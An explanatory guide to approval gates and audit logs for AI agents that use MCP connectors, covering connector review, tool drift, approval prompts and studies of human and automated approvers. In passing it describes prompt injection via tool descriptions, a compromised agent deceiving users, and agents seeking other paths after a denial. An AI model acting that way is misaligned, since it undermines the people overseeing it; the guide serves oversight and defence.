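# Approval Gates and Audit Logs for AI Agent Connectors

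## What connectors, approvals and audit logs are

An approval gate is a point where software stops an AI agent until a person, or a rule set by a person, allows it to continue. An audit log is a time-ordered record of these decisions and the agent's subsequent actions, kept so that others can check them later. Organisations began to need both when AI systems moved from answering questions to acting in other software, such as by sending email, changing files and editing customer records. Investigators need the log to find out what an agent did and who allowed it, but the log can show who allowed an action only if the action required approval.

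### From a sentence to a changed record

Suppose a salesperson types to an AI assistant at work: "Harbour Street Bakery has a new phone number, 020 7946 0114. Please update their record." The record is in a customer database, a separate product with its own logins. A language model produces only text, so it cannot reach that database on its own. The assistant has to work as an agent, an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions in other software. In practice, an agent is a model together with an ordinary program that gives the model its instructions, reads its output and exchanges data with the other software.

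The agent reaches the database through a connector, the software link through which an agent reads from or acts on an outside service. A connector offers a set of functions, known as tools. This one has two, `find_customer` and `update_customer`. The program asks the connector for the list, which comes with a description of each tool and of the inputs it needs, and puts that list before the model along with the salesperson's sentence. The model outputs a request to run `find_customer` with the bakery's name. The program passes the request on, and the connector returns two matches, because the bakery has two branches. The model picks one of them and outputs a second request. In the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connectors, the core of that request looks like this:

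```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "update_customer",
    "arguments": { "customer_id": "C-2291", "phone": "020 7946 0114" }
  }
}
```

This is a tool call, which is one request by an agent to one function of a connector, with its inputs. The connector translates the request into the form the database accepts. The database then changes the number and returns a result, and the model writes a short reply to the salesperson.

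The model chose `C-2291` from search results that the salesperson did not see. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, centers on this gap between a person's request and the final tool call. Between the two there may be planning steps, documents that the agent retrieved, output from earlier tools and inputs that the model wrote itself. The review's definition of a tool call includes reads as well as writes. A search doesn't change the database, but someone must still have the authority to run it.

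The database accepts the request only if the connector is authorized to make it. The salesperson had earlier signed in to the database from the assistant and agreed to let the assistant use the account. The database then issued an access token, a string of characters that the connector sends with each request in place of a password. Every token has a scope, the set of permissions attached to it, such as permission to read customer records, or to read and change them. If the scope covers only reading, the database refuses the update, whatever the model outputs. A connector may also leave forbidden tools off its list. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers tool calls, allows the list to vary with the caller's scopes.

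Scopes are coarse, though. A token that permits this change to one phone number also permits it on every other record the salesperson can edit. Surapani and colleagues therefore separate authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether policy and delegated authority allow it. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a particular request. In the bakery example, the database can check the token and the scope, but not whether anyone asked for this change.

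### The Model Context Protocol

MCP is an open standard by which AI applications find and call the tools that a connector offers. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. Until then, developers often had to write a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a service. In December 2025, Anthropic donated the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation (Model Context Protocol Blog, 2025). Anthropic said the project's governance model would stay the same. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (2026), by lead maintainers Soria Parra and Delimarsky, reports more than 700 million downloads of the project's development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with more than 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, and counts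 of tool calls come closer. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many tool calls through MCP in August 2026 as in January. ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*, a Japanese report on a talk by Soria Parra, gives a figure for Claude of over 1.2 billion tool calls a month in the first quarter of 2026. The maintainers and the foundation have an interest in large numbers, but even a small fraction of Claude's total would be far more calls than people could check one at a time.

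The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes the format of messages but leaves most decisions about approval to application developers. Under the specification, a human "should" always be able to deny a tool call, and applications "should" show confirmation prompts. In technical standards, "should" marks a strong recommendation and "must" a requirement, so a product can follow MCP without ever asking for approval. A buyer therefore can't tell from MCP support alone whether a product asks for approval. The version of 28 July 2026 also made the protocol stateless, which means that no session links one request to the next (Model Context Protocol Blog, 2026). Anyone who wants a log to show which calls belonged to the same task has to arrange for that separately.

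### Four decisions that share one word

When someone in an organisation says that an agent "had approval", the phrase can refer to any of four decisions.

| Decision | Who makes it | What that person has in view | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install approval | An administrator or reviewer | The connector, its tools and the permissions it needs | Everyone allowed to use the connector, until someone withdraws the approval |
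| Account linking | A user | A sign-in page and a list of permissions | Every request under that user's token, until the token expires or someone revokes it |
| Plan approval | Usually the user who set the task | A description of the steps ahead | Those steps, for one task |
| Action approval | Usually the same user | One tool call with its inputs | That call |

An install approval is an administrator's decision about whether an organisation may use a connector, who may use it and with which permissions. The administrator makes this decision before anyone has typed a request, so it covers a kind of access rather than a particular use. Some smaller product settings work the same way. According to Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026), a new feature that lets connectors supply written instructions along with their tools is on by default for the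 Pro, Max and Ultra plans, but an administrator must enable it on Team plans.

A user who links an account consents to the connection, not to every action later taken through it, though the two are easy to confuse because the user did click "Allow". Emilia Protocol gives the example of a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that software uses to obtain new access tokens. The token shows that the user once consented to the integration, but not that they authorised today's wire transfer. Emilia Protocol is a vendor with an interest in this field, but its argument holds regardless. In the bakery example, the salesperson may have linked the account months before the phone number changed.

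Plan approval happens closer to the action. The agent might propose to find the bakery's record, replace the number and email the bakery to confirm, and the salesperson might agree. But the agent has not yet run the search, so the salesperson is approving a sensible plan without knowing that there are two branches or which one's record the model will change.

Only an action approval shows `C-2291` to someone. The Model Context Protocol recommends that applications show users the inputs of a call before sending it, so that users can catch data about to be leaked by accident or through malice. The connector can also respond to a tool call by requesting more input, in which case the application asks the user and sends the call again with the answer. Smith (2026) reports in *MCP Servers Now Carry Their Own Playbooks* that Anthropic's latest release lets tool builders require human approval before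 risky actions. People who face many approval prompts read each one less carefully, a decline known as approval fatigue. Many systems therefore leave some of the decisions to an automated approver, which is a rule or a model that allows or blocks an action in place of a person.

None of the four decisions implies any of the others. A firm can allow a connector that no employee links to an account. An employee can link an account and let the agent run for weeks without seeing an approval prompt. If a manager asks after a mishap whether "it" had approval, a useful answer specifies which decision was made, who made it and what that person could see at the time.

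### Audit logs and engineers' logs

Almost all software writes logs, which engineers read to find faults. For the change to the bakery's phone number, such a log might hold a single line with the time, the address of the database, a success code and a duration of 143 milliseconds. An engineer can tell from this that the call worked and how long it took. The line doesn't show whose token the connector used or whether anyone approved the change. Engineers can also keep only a sample of such lines, or delete them after a week, because losing a few rarely makes faults harder to find.

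An audit log is for readers who were not present and may have reason to doubt the people involved. For agent connectors, it needs two kinds of entry. An approval record shows who or what approved something, exactly what they approved and on what terms. An action record shows what an agent did, under whose authority and with what result. The log should also be tamper-evident, meaning that readers can detect later changes to it.

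Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, draw the same distinction for the whole life of a language model, from its training data to its daily operation. They define an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical decisions with owners, approvals, waivers and limits on use. They write that the tools developers use to track their models record versions and settings in detail but often omit who approved a change, under what conditions and why. They illustrate this with an imagined bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's reviewers need to know which version was running and who had approved it, but in many real deployments, they say, these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The example shows what an investigator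 would look for, but does not measure how often firms fail to keep it.

One tool call may produce both a line in the engineers' log and an action record in the audit log, and a shared identifier lets a reader move from one to the other. It is a mistake for an organisation to assume that it has an audit log just because its engineers log everything.

### Accountability

Ojewale and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, say accountability requires an identifiable actor, someone entitled to question that actor and hold them responsible, and possible consequences. The questioning can happen through an internal review, a regulator or a court. In everyday use, accountability can instead mean blame, good intentions or just the existence of a paper trail. If the number went to the wrong branch of the bakery, the actor might be the salesperson who approved the call, the questioner a sales manager,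 and the consequence losing the right to approve such changes.

Records link a decision or action to a particular actor, and anyone questioning that actor can check the answers against them. Records don't impose consequences by themselves, but a manager, regulator or court can use them as evidence for doing so.

An agent fits this definition badly. A log can identify it down to the model version, and an engineer can switch it off, but only a person or an organisation can be reprimanded or fined. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues treat the human user as the source of legitimate authority. They hold that every consequential action should be traceable to a human, stay within what that human delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. They find few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions from end to end. Tracing an action to a human means following the delegation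 chain, the sequence of people, agents and services through which authority passed to the agent. In a large organisation, that chain may include several people who each made a different one of the four decisions.

### An invented case

The following firm and its staff are invented, and serve as the running example.

A firm of 400 people keeps its customer data in one database. A data owner is responsible for what the database holds and who may use it. The sales manager wants the sales team to be able to ask an AI agent about customers, and requests a connector to the database. An IT security reviewer examines the request and approves the connector on 3 March.

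The connector then offers two tools. `find_customer` returns the names that match a search, and `read_customer` returns the record of one customer. The reviewer's decision is only an install approval. On 3 March, nobody has yet linked an account or approved a plan or an action. Both tools are read-only, so a salesperson at this firm who typed the sentence about Harbour Street Bakery would at best get the record back with the old phone number still in it.

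## Deciding which connectors may be installed

The fictional firm's approval of 3 March was one step in a process that begins when someone asks for a connector and ends when someone withdraws it. Vendors usually call a connector built on MCP an "MCP server" or just a "server".

### From request to withdrawal

| Step | Who acts | What can go wrong | How that shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The person who needs the connector | The purpose is too vague to judge | The reviewer can't tell which tools the purpose needs |
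| Hold | The software | The connector already works while it waits | The log has tool calls from before the decision |
| Review | A security reviewer, with the data owner where necessary | The reviewer reads the vendor's description but not the list of tools | The approval record has no list of tools |
| Decision | An approver who is not the requester | The approval covers more people or tools than the purpose needs | Many people have access and few use it |
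| Activation | An administrator | The administrator turns on more than the approver allowed | The live settings differ from the approval record |
| Periodic review | The approver | Nobody does it, or the approver renews everything at once | Approvals are past their date, or dozens of renewals carry the same time |
| Withdrawal | An administrator | Access tokens stay valid after the connector leaves the list | The outside service still receives its requests |

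A request should state a specific task so that the reviewer can judge which tools it needs. If the sales team needs to look up customers' contact details during calls, that justifies a search tool and a read tool, but no tool that writes. A purpose as vague as "productivity" could justify any tool. A good time to ask for the purpose is just after software blocks a tool call. Danialy's *MCP approval workflow* describes a product from the vendor Speakeasy that does this. The blocked agent's user gets a link to a form asking why they need the server, and they can fill it in without an account on the product.

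Agents must be unable to reach a connector while it awaits approval, and a "pending" label alone does not stop them. LiteLLM makes a gateway, a server between agents and connectors that can check, block and log tool calls. According to LiteLLM's *MCP Server Submissions*, the gateway saves a new submission as `pending_review` and adds it to the registry, where agents get their tools, only after an administrator approves it.

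ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to handle internal IT requests, divides the rest of the work into three phases in its *MCP server approval workflow*. In the first, an "AI steward" starts with an architecture review, a risk assessment and a stakeholder review. In the second, an agent uses the server as a test and someone checks the output. In the third, the server goes into use. The steward ends each phase by clicking "Mark as Complete". A click doesn't prove that the test took place, so a firm that wants evidence should keep the test output with the approval.

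Approving a connector does not activate it. In Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, an administrator first activates a server, then grants each agent permission to use it, according to *Activate Approved MCP Servers and Manage Tool Access*. An agent that schedules meetings should get the calendar server but not the mail server. Where a connector joins two companies' products, two administrators may have to act. To let ChatGPT use Outlook, for example, one administrator enables the actions in ChatGPT, and another consents to the permissions in Microsoft Entra, which manages the firm's accounts. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains that ChatGPT labels a permission "Approved" if the last successful approval included it. The label therefore doesn't show whether an administrator has since revoked the permission in Entra.

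Withdrawing approval may not end a connector's access immediately or completely. LiteLLM removes a server from its registry as soon as an administrator rejects it, and a ServiceNow steward can pause a server's traffic, but Anthropic warns that changes to a role can take up to 15 minutes to apply. Removing a connector from a list also doesn't necessarily revoke the tokens that the outside service has issued. The administrator should revoke those at the service too, then check that requests have stopped.

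### What the reviewer needs to find out

- Who publishes the connector, and who hosts it? These may be different companies. Anyone can write a connector for a well-known database, and whoever hosts it can see the requests and results that pass through. Danialy suggests checking whether the publisher's web domain matches, how long the server has been in a registry and where its source code is.
- Which tools does it offer? The reviewer should fetch the list from the running connector, using the same kind of account that staff will have, because the list can vary with the caller's scopes.
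- Which of the tools write or delete? A vendor's "read-only" label is a claim that the reviewer can check against test records. Tools that send messages belong here too, since nobody can reliably recall an email.
- Which scopes does it ask for? A connector that only looks up customers has no need for permission to edit them.
- Whose data does it reach? A salesperson's own account may open records about customers, colleagues and suppliers, although the request mentioned only customers.
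- Whose credentials does it use? If all users act through one shared account, the service's own log shows only that account.
- Where does the data go? A customer record may pass from the database to the connector's host, then to the AI application and the company that runs the model. Each of these may store it on different terms.

Some answers will rest only on the vendor's word, and the reviewer should mark those answers. Microsoft asks the owner of each server in its internal catalogue to declare in writing what the server does, which data it touches, how callers sign in and where it runs. Reviewers then connect to the server as an agent would and compare the tools it offers with the declaration. They also test for prompt injection, in which text hidden in a tool's description or results steers the model into unsafe actions.

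### Who decides, for whom and for how long

The person who requests a connector should not be the one who approves it, a rule security staff call separation of duties. The sales manager has targets to meet and gains from the connector, while much of the harm from a bad one would fall on customers. Requiring a second person also helps if someone steals the manager's login, because the thief could file a request but not approve it.

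Software often leaves a way around approval. In LiteLLM, only people with a team's key go through the submission process, and an administrator can add a server directly. Anthropic warns that anyone whose role lets them manage identity and access can edit that role to give themselves more access. A small firm may not have a second person qualified to review connectors, but it can still set up an alert to someone outside IT whenever a connector becomes active without a matching request.

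An IT reviewer can judge the publisher, the host and the scopes. Whether salespeople should read customer records through an AI agent is a question for the data owner. The data owner should have to agree when a connector does any of the following:

- gives people access to data they could not reach before
- changes or deletes records
- copies records in bulk
- sends records to a company that does not already hold them.

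At the invented firm, the data owner agreed before 3 March that salespeople could look up customers one at a time. A connector to a calendar of public holidays needs no such agreement.

The approver also chooses who gets the connector. Approving it for one person exposes the least data, but each colleague who wants it later needs another request and review. Approving it for the whole organisation takes one decision but gives it to hundreds of people who have no use for it, and prompt injection could manipulate any of their agents. A team is usually the right scope, because the stated purpose usually belongs to a team. Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization* describes how to pilot a connector with one team by selecting that team's role and leaving the standard roles unchecked. Organisation-wide approval suits connectors that only read material all staff can already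 see.

Approvals from different teams can combine to give someone access that nobody intended. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, a member of two groups gets the more permissive of the two settings for each tool, so they can use a tool that one group's role blocks if the other's allows it. To keep a tool from everyone, the administrator has to block it in the organisation-wide policy, which no role can override.

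An approval should also have an expiry date. Otherwise it can remain in force long after the pilot has ended or the requester has left. On that date, the approver checks who still uses the connector and what has changed, then renews the approval or lets it lapse. The connector's owner needs a warning some weeks ahead, because a connector that stops working during a busy week will turn people against the process. The approval procedures that ServiceNow and LiteLLM publish include no expiry date, so a firm that uses either may have to keep the dates in its own register.

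### The update of 20 April

On 20 April, the vendor of the firm's connector adds a third tool, `export_customers`, which returns every customer record that matches a filter as a single file. The connector keeps its name and address, and the approval of 3 March named only the connector, so the firm's software treats the new tool as approved and offers it to agents the next time they fetch the connector's list of tools. Salespeople who have already linked their accounts don't have to sign in again, because their tokens permit reading customer records and an export counts as reading. Nobody at the firm has reviewed the tool, and the data owner agreed only to lookups of one customer at a time.

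The vendor is allowed to do this. Anthropic lets the developer of a connector in its public directory add, change or remove tools by updating the server, without resubmitting it. A reviewer approves changes to the tool names on the directory page, but server updates don't wait for that approval. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* also said that there was "no scheduled re-review" and that Claude would pick up new tools on the next connection. The current version omits that wording, but developers still don't have to resubmit.

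The non-profit Center for Internet Security's *Securing the Integration Protocol* treats such changes as a separate risk, which it calls capability drift. It requires organisations to keep a baseline of what each server can do, detect departures from it and deny new capabilities by default. An approval therefore has to name a version of the connector. This can be difficult because a vendor that hosts a connector usually runs only the latest version and may not number it. The firm can create its own version identifier by computing a hash of the tool list. A hash is a short string computed from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash, and for practical purposes any change to the text gives a different one.

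```python
import hashlib, json

def fingerprint(tools):
    ordered = sorted(tools, key=lambda tool: tool["name"])
    text = json.dumps(ordered, sort_keys=True,
                      separators=(",", ":"), ensure_ascii=False)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()
```

The input is the complete list of tools that the connector returns, including each tool's name, description and inputs. The function sorts the tools by name and writes the list in a fixed format, so that harmless changes in order or spacing don't raise an alarm. It then returns a 64-character fingerprint. The reviewer computes the fingerprint on 3 March and stores it in the approval record with the list, because the fingerprint alone can show that something changed but not what changed.

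From then on, the gateway repeats the calculation whenever it fetches the list. If the result matches, the gateway passes the list on. If not, it compares each tool with the approved version, lets agents keep those that are identical, and withholds the rest until someone reviews them. On 20 April, `find_customer` and `read_customer` would have kept working, and no agent would have seen `export_customers`.

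A new tool or a changed tool description should always trigger a review. The description matters even if the tool does the same as before, because the model uses descriptions to select and call tools. Changes to inputs also need review, including optional ones. An optional `include_payment_details` on `read_customer` would break nothing but would expose data that the reviewer never considered. A new scope, sign-in method, publisher or host changes the answers to several of the reviewer's questions and justifies repeating the whole review. If the vendor only removes a tool, telling the people who used it is enough.

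The Speakeasy product that Danialy describes checks once a day for changes in scopes, sign-in method, requested credentials and published security warnings. A check limited to those four would miss the export tool, which needs no new scope. Danialy also points out that a server can change its behaviour without changing its published interface. For example, if the vendor altered `find_customer` to return home addresses along with names, the tool list and its fingerprint would stay the same. A firm that runs the connector on its own machines can prevent this by locking the code to one version. If the vendor hosts the connector, the firm depends on narrow scopes, a contract that requires notice of changes, and repeated tests.

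### How seven products treat a new tool

An app for the workplace chat product Slack can include several MCP servers. According to Slack's *Admin approval for apps with MCP servers*, an administrator sees all the permissions the app requests and can allow or deny each server individually. If a workspace doesn't require administrator approval, members install the app themselves after seeing a consent screen. According to *Bringing more control over your connectors* (2026), from the French AI company Mistral, an administrator can switch off a single tool, such as `delete_file`, for the whole organisation or for one workspace.

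| Product | What the administrator approves | What the vendor's approval or control pages describe as logged |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | The app and each of its servers | Only the current status of each server |
| ServiceNow | The server | An approval record for each server |
| LiteLLM | The server | Submitter, time of submission and status, with optional notes on a rejection |
| Mistral | The connector and single tools, by workspace or organisation | Connection tests, but no approvals |
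| OpenAI | The app and, for many apps, single actions | App activity and account linking, for eligible Enterprise and Edu customers |
| Anthropic | The connector and single tools, by role or organisation | No log of approvals |
| Microsoft | The server, then each agent's permission to use it | A record of what the administrator approved and why |

A gap in the right-hand column doesn't prove that the product keeps no log, so a buyer should ask the vendor to show the complete log entry for one approved connector. Even a documented record may lack basic information. LiteLLM's published sample records name the person who submitted a server but not the person who approved it. By contrast, *MCP Approval Workflow*, by the connector security vendor Runlayer, promises an audit log entry for every approval and rejection, although the reviewer's notes are optional.

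Slack requires a new approval when an app adds a server from a different domain. This rule would not cover the export tool, because the tool would be added to a server that the administrator had already allowed.

OpenAI has two arrangements. For a server that a customer adds itself, *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and their inputs, taken at the first approval. New tools stay off until an administrator refreshes the list and enables them, and the administrator sees changes to existing tools side by side with the old version. This would have stopped the export tool. However, calls can fail when the live server no longer matches the snapshot, and ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators that a review is due, so they may first learn of the change from user complaints. Some compatible changes, such as an added optional input, may keep working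 without a review.

For other apps, OpenAI lets administrators choose in advance, where the app supports it, whether to enable all new actions, only new read actions or none. Enabling only new read actions would still let the export tool through if ChatGPT classed it as a read. *Managing MCP tools*, from the integration company Boomi, describes an approach similar to the snapshot, in which Boomi marks a changed tool "Stale" and leaves the update to the customer.

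Anthropic lets administrators set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for the whole organisation. Before relying on these settings, an administrator should add a tool to a test server and check which one it receives.

Microsoft says that every server inside the company has an owner and an approval record, and that a change to a tool's description automatically triggers a new review. But it is introducing agents for Microsoft 365 Copilot that fetch their tools from the server at the moment of use, starting with agents that Microsoft publishes itself. itelio's *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors*, a repost of Microsoft's notice to administrators, describes the change. The administrator's page shows a placeholder where the list of tools used to be, and administrators can't turn the feature off separately, although they can still disable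 the whole agent. Microsoft automatically screens new and changed tools and blocks those that fail. This screening can catch a tool that breaks Microsoft's rules, but it can't check whether a tool goes beyond what the data owner at a particular firm agreed to, such as single lookups only.

### Connectors that nobody requested

All these controls apply to connectors that pass through the organisation's settings, and many don't. Anthropic's role permissions don't cover connectors that members run on their own computers. LaunchNotes, a software company that offers a connector, tells customers that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can connect without their organisation's approval. Pleo, which makes software for company spending, notes that many organisations let staff add servers to agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio without asking an administrator. Microsoft's *Define MCP Server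 and Tool Approval Policy* warns that new servers don't need a security review by default, whether Microsoft activates them in its catalogue, other vendors supply them or a firm's own developers build them.

To find these connectors, a firm has to combine several sources. Microsoft wants to use monitoring software on laptops, code repositories, the settings of developers' editors, its gateway and the tools with which non-programmers build agents, though it says parts of this are still a goal. A firm can also check the outside services, since many list the applications that hold tokens for their accounts. Microsoft employees who connect to an unapproved server get a reminder and a way to register it, which is sensible because people who expect punishment will hide the next server they use.

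A slow review queue makes the problem worse. If ten requests arrive each week and the reviewer can finish eight, then after twelve weeks 24 requests are waiting and a new one will take about three weeks. Setting up a connector on a laptop may take ten minutes, so a salesperson who needs one for a call that afternoon will be tempted to skip the review. The security team then knows less about the connectors in use than it would with a quicker, lighter review. Microsoft reports that its reviews have become faster and that unapproved servers have declined, but it gives no figures for either.

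The usual remedy is to spend less time on harmless requests. If simple rules could settle five of those ten weekly requests, the reviewer would have five left to review and could clear three from the backlog every week. Microsoft recommends classifying servers by the data they access, the actions they can take and whether they call external systems. The tiers below follow the same idea, with illustrative times that do not come from any standard.

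| Tier | Typical connector | Who decides | Review time | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Reads material that all staff can already see, from a known publisher | A rule, or one reviewer | Same working day | 12 months |
| Medium | Reads personal or confidential data, or makes changes that users can undo | Reviewer and data owner | 3 working days | 6 months |
| High | Deletes, pays, sends outside the firm or exports in bulk | Reviewer, data owner and head of security, after a test | 10 working days | 3 months |

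A connector belongs in the tier of its most powerful enabled tool. The firm's connector was in the medium tier on 3 March, and the export tool would have moved it to the high tier on 20 April. With a product that can block individual tools, the reviewer could have left the export tool off and kept the connector in the medium tier.

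## Deciding which agent actions need approval

An install approval settles which tools an agent can call, but not which calls should run without a check. A salesperson's agent might look up forty customers in a day, and approving each lookup would achieve little. If the agent then drafts an email to all forty, someone should read it before it goes out.

### Sorting actions by what they could do

How closely to check an action depends on four properties: whether it is reversible, whether it reaches people outside the organisation, how sensitive the data is, and how much money or how many records it involves. Based on these, the software allows the action without approval, sends it to an automated approver, asks a person to approve it, or refuses it. The limits in this table are illustrative, and each organisation would set its own.

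| Property | Run freely | Automated approver | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing it | The call changes nothing | The user can restore the earlier state | Nobody can reliably restore the earlier state |
| Reach | Only the user sees the result | Colleagues see it | People outside the organisation receive it |
| Data | The user's team works with it daily | Confidential data from outside the user's usual work | Health, bank or identity data |
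| Amount | Up to 5 records | 6 to 50 records | More than 50 records, or any payment |

Each call takes the strictest route that any of its properties requires. `read_customer` runs without approval because it returns one record of a kind the sales team uses daily. Changing the bakery's phone number goes to the automated approver, provided the database keeps the old number. A person must approve an email to the bakery confirming the change, as well as a call to `export_customers` that returns 1,900 records. Limits on amounts should also apply to a whole task, because 1,900 single lookups copy as much data as one export. If the law or government guidance calls for human oversight of a decision, that overrides the table.

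Refusal is for actions that the organisation never wants an agent to take, even if an employee asks, such as sending a customer export to a private email address or switching off the audit log. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a category in auto mode, the automated approver for the company's coding agent. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to outside destinations, and customers can add their own refusals.

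Choosing a route requires more than a tool's name. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model label MCP tools from their names, descriptions and input formats, then simulated rules that banned a whole category of action, such as deleting. Rules based on the model's labels failed to block 14% of the tools in a banned category. A person should therefore check the labels when reviewing the connector. The gateway should also inspect the inputs of each call, since an email to a colleague and an email to a customer belong on different routes.

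Some companies already combine these routes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three of Anthropic's customers. An engineer at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous commands in their settings. One engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode and checks every call himself when he works on live infrastructure. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the product, so they don't show how common these practices are.

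### What the approver has to see

A prompt that reads "Allow update_customer?" gives the salesperson nothing to check. A useful prompt shows the exact inputs, the destination and the effect:

```
Change a phone number in the customer database

Customer       Harbour Street Bakery, Station Road branch (C-2291)
Old number     020 7946 0187
New number     020 7946 0114
Other match    Harbour Street Bakery, Market Square branch (C-1146)
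You asked      "Harbour Street Bakery has a new phone number,
               020 7946 0114. Please update their record."
Can be undone  Yes, the database keeps the old number
```

The "Other match" line helps the salesperson notice if the agent picked the wrong branch. The last line follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, that prompts should show whether users can recover from an action.

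The gateway should fill in these lines from the call and the database, not from the agent's description. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with the help of an agent that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed that the agent was deceiving them. The warnings that worked interrupted people and were quick to verify.

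*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the display matters. Eighty volunteers each used one of four displays to judge 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
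| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a log of all earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. With only 20 people per display, the further gain from organising it around the consequence could be due to chance. Reviewers also refused slightly more legitimate requests when the display showed more information, which matters when comparing designs.

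Hossain and colleagues wanted to catch harm that isn't visible in any single tool call. In their example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An earlier step copies raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, so the reviewer needs to know where the file's contents came from. Even with the best display, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the same number as with the plain log.

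Automated approvers also need to know what effect a command will have. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that the same command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. They ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and gave a model a report of the command's effects. They tested the method on dangerous tasks paired with harmless ones that had the same request and command. Without the report, the model blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless tasks, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, these figures fell to 1.0% and 7.8%.

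A connector usually acts on a live service, so a trial run could send a real email or change a real record. The vendor can instead offer a preview that shows what a call would do without doing it. For `export_customers`, an approver learns more from the number of matching records than from the filter.

### Changed inputs, silence and refusals

An approval covers what the approver saw and nothing else. If the salesperson approves a change to `C-2291` and the agent then submits `C-1146`, that is a new decision, even though the tool and the user are the same. The gateway can enforce this with a hash, as it does for tool lists:

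1. When it shows the prompt, it computes a hash of the connector, the tool, all the inputs and the contents of any attachment.
2. Just before it sends the call, it computes the hash again.
3. If the two match, it sends the call and marks the approval as used, so that one approval can't pay an invoice twice.
4. If they differ, it discards the approval and asks again.

The hash has to cover an attachment's contents because the file can change while its name stays the same. The gateway should also request approval again if the record has changed since the prompt appeared, for example because a colleague has corrected the number.

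If nobody answers, the request should expire without running, since the approver may just be in a meeting. A ten-minute limit might suit a salesperson who is waiting for the result, while an overnight job needs a deputy approver or has to wait until morning. The log should record expiries separately from refusals, because only a refusal shows that someone judged the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a related rule, in which auto mode hands over to the user after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in one session, and stops the process if no user is there to ask.

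Yan suggests an exception for actions that users can undo. The software shows a short countdown and goes ahead unless the user cancels. This would suit an entry in the user's own calendar, but not any action that the table assigns to a person.

*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are built to look for another path after a denial. A person who refuses an export probably objects to the data leaving the database, not to the particular tool. The refusal should therefore cover any action with the same outcome, and later requests in the same task should show the approver any earlier refusals.

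### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Good prompts only help if people read them. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that compared human reviewers with its automated approver. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt switched to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it never ran anything dangerous.

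The testers caught 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier model behind auto mode caught 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells of the table were calculated by subtraction from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
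| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, and missed 110. Human review of every prompt caught six commands that the classifier missed.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. However, each tester faced only one planted command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. The classifier's catch rate did not change with session length.

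Data from everyday use of Claude Code support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Users also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a clumsy design.

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, with 7 being damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

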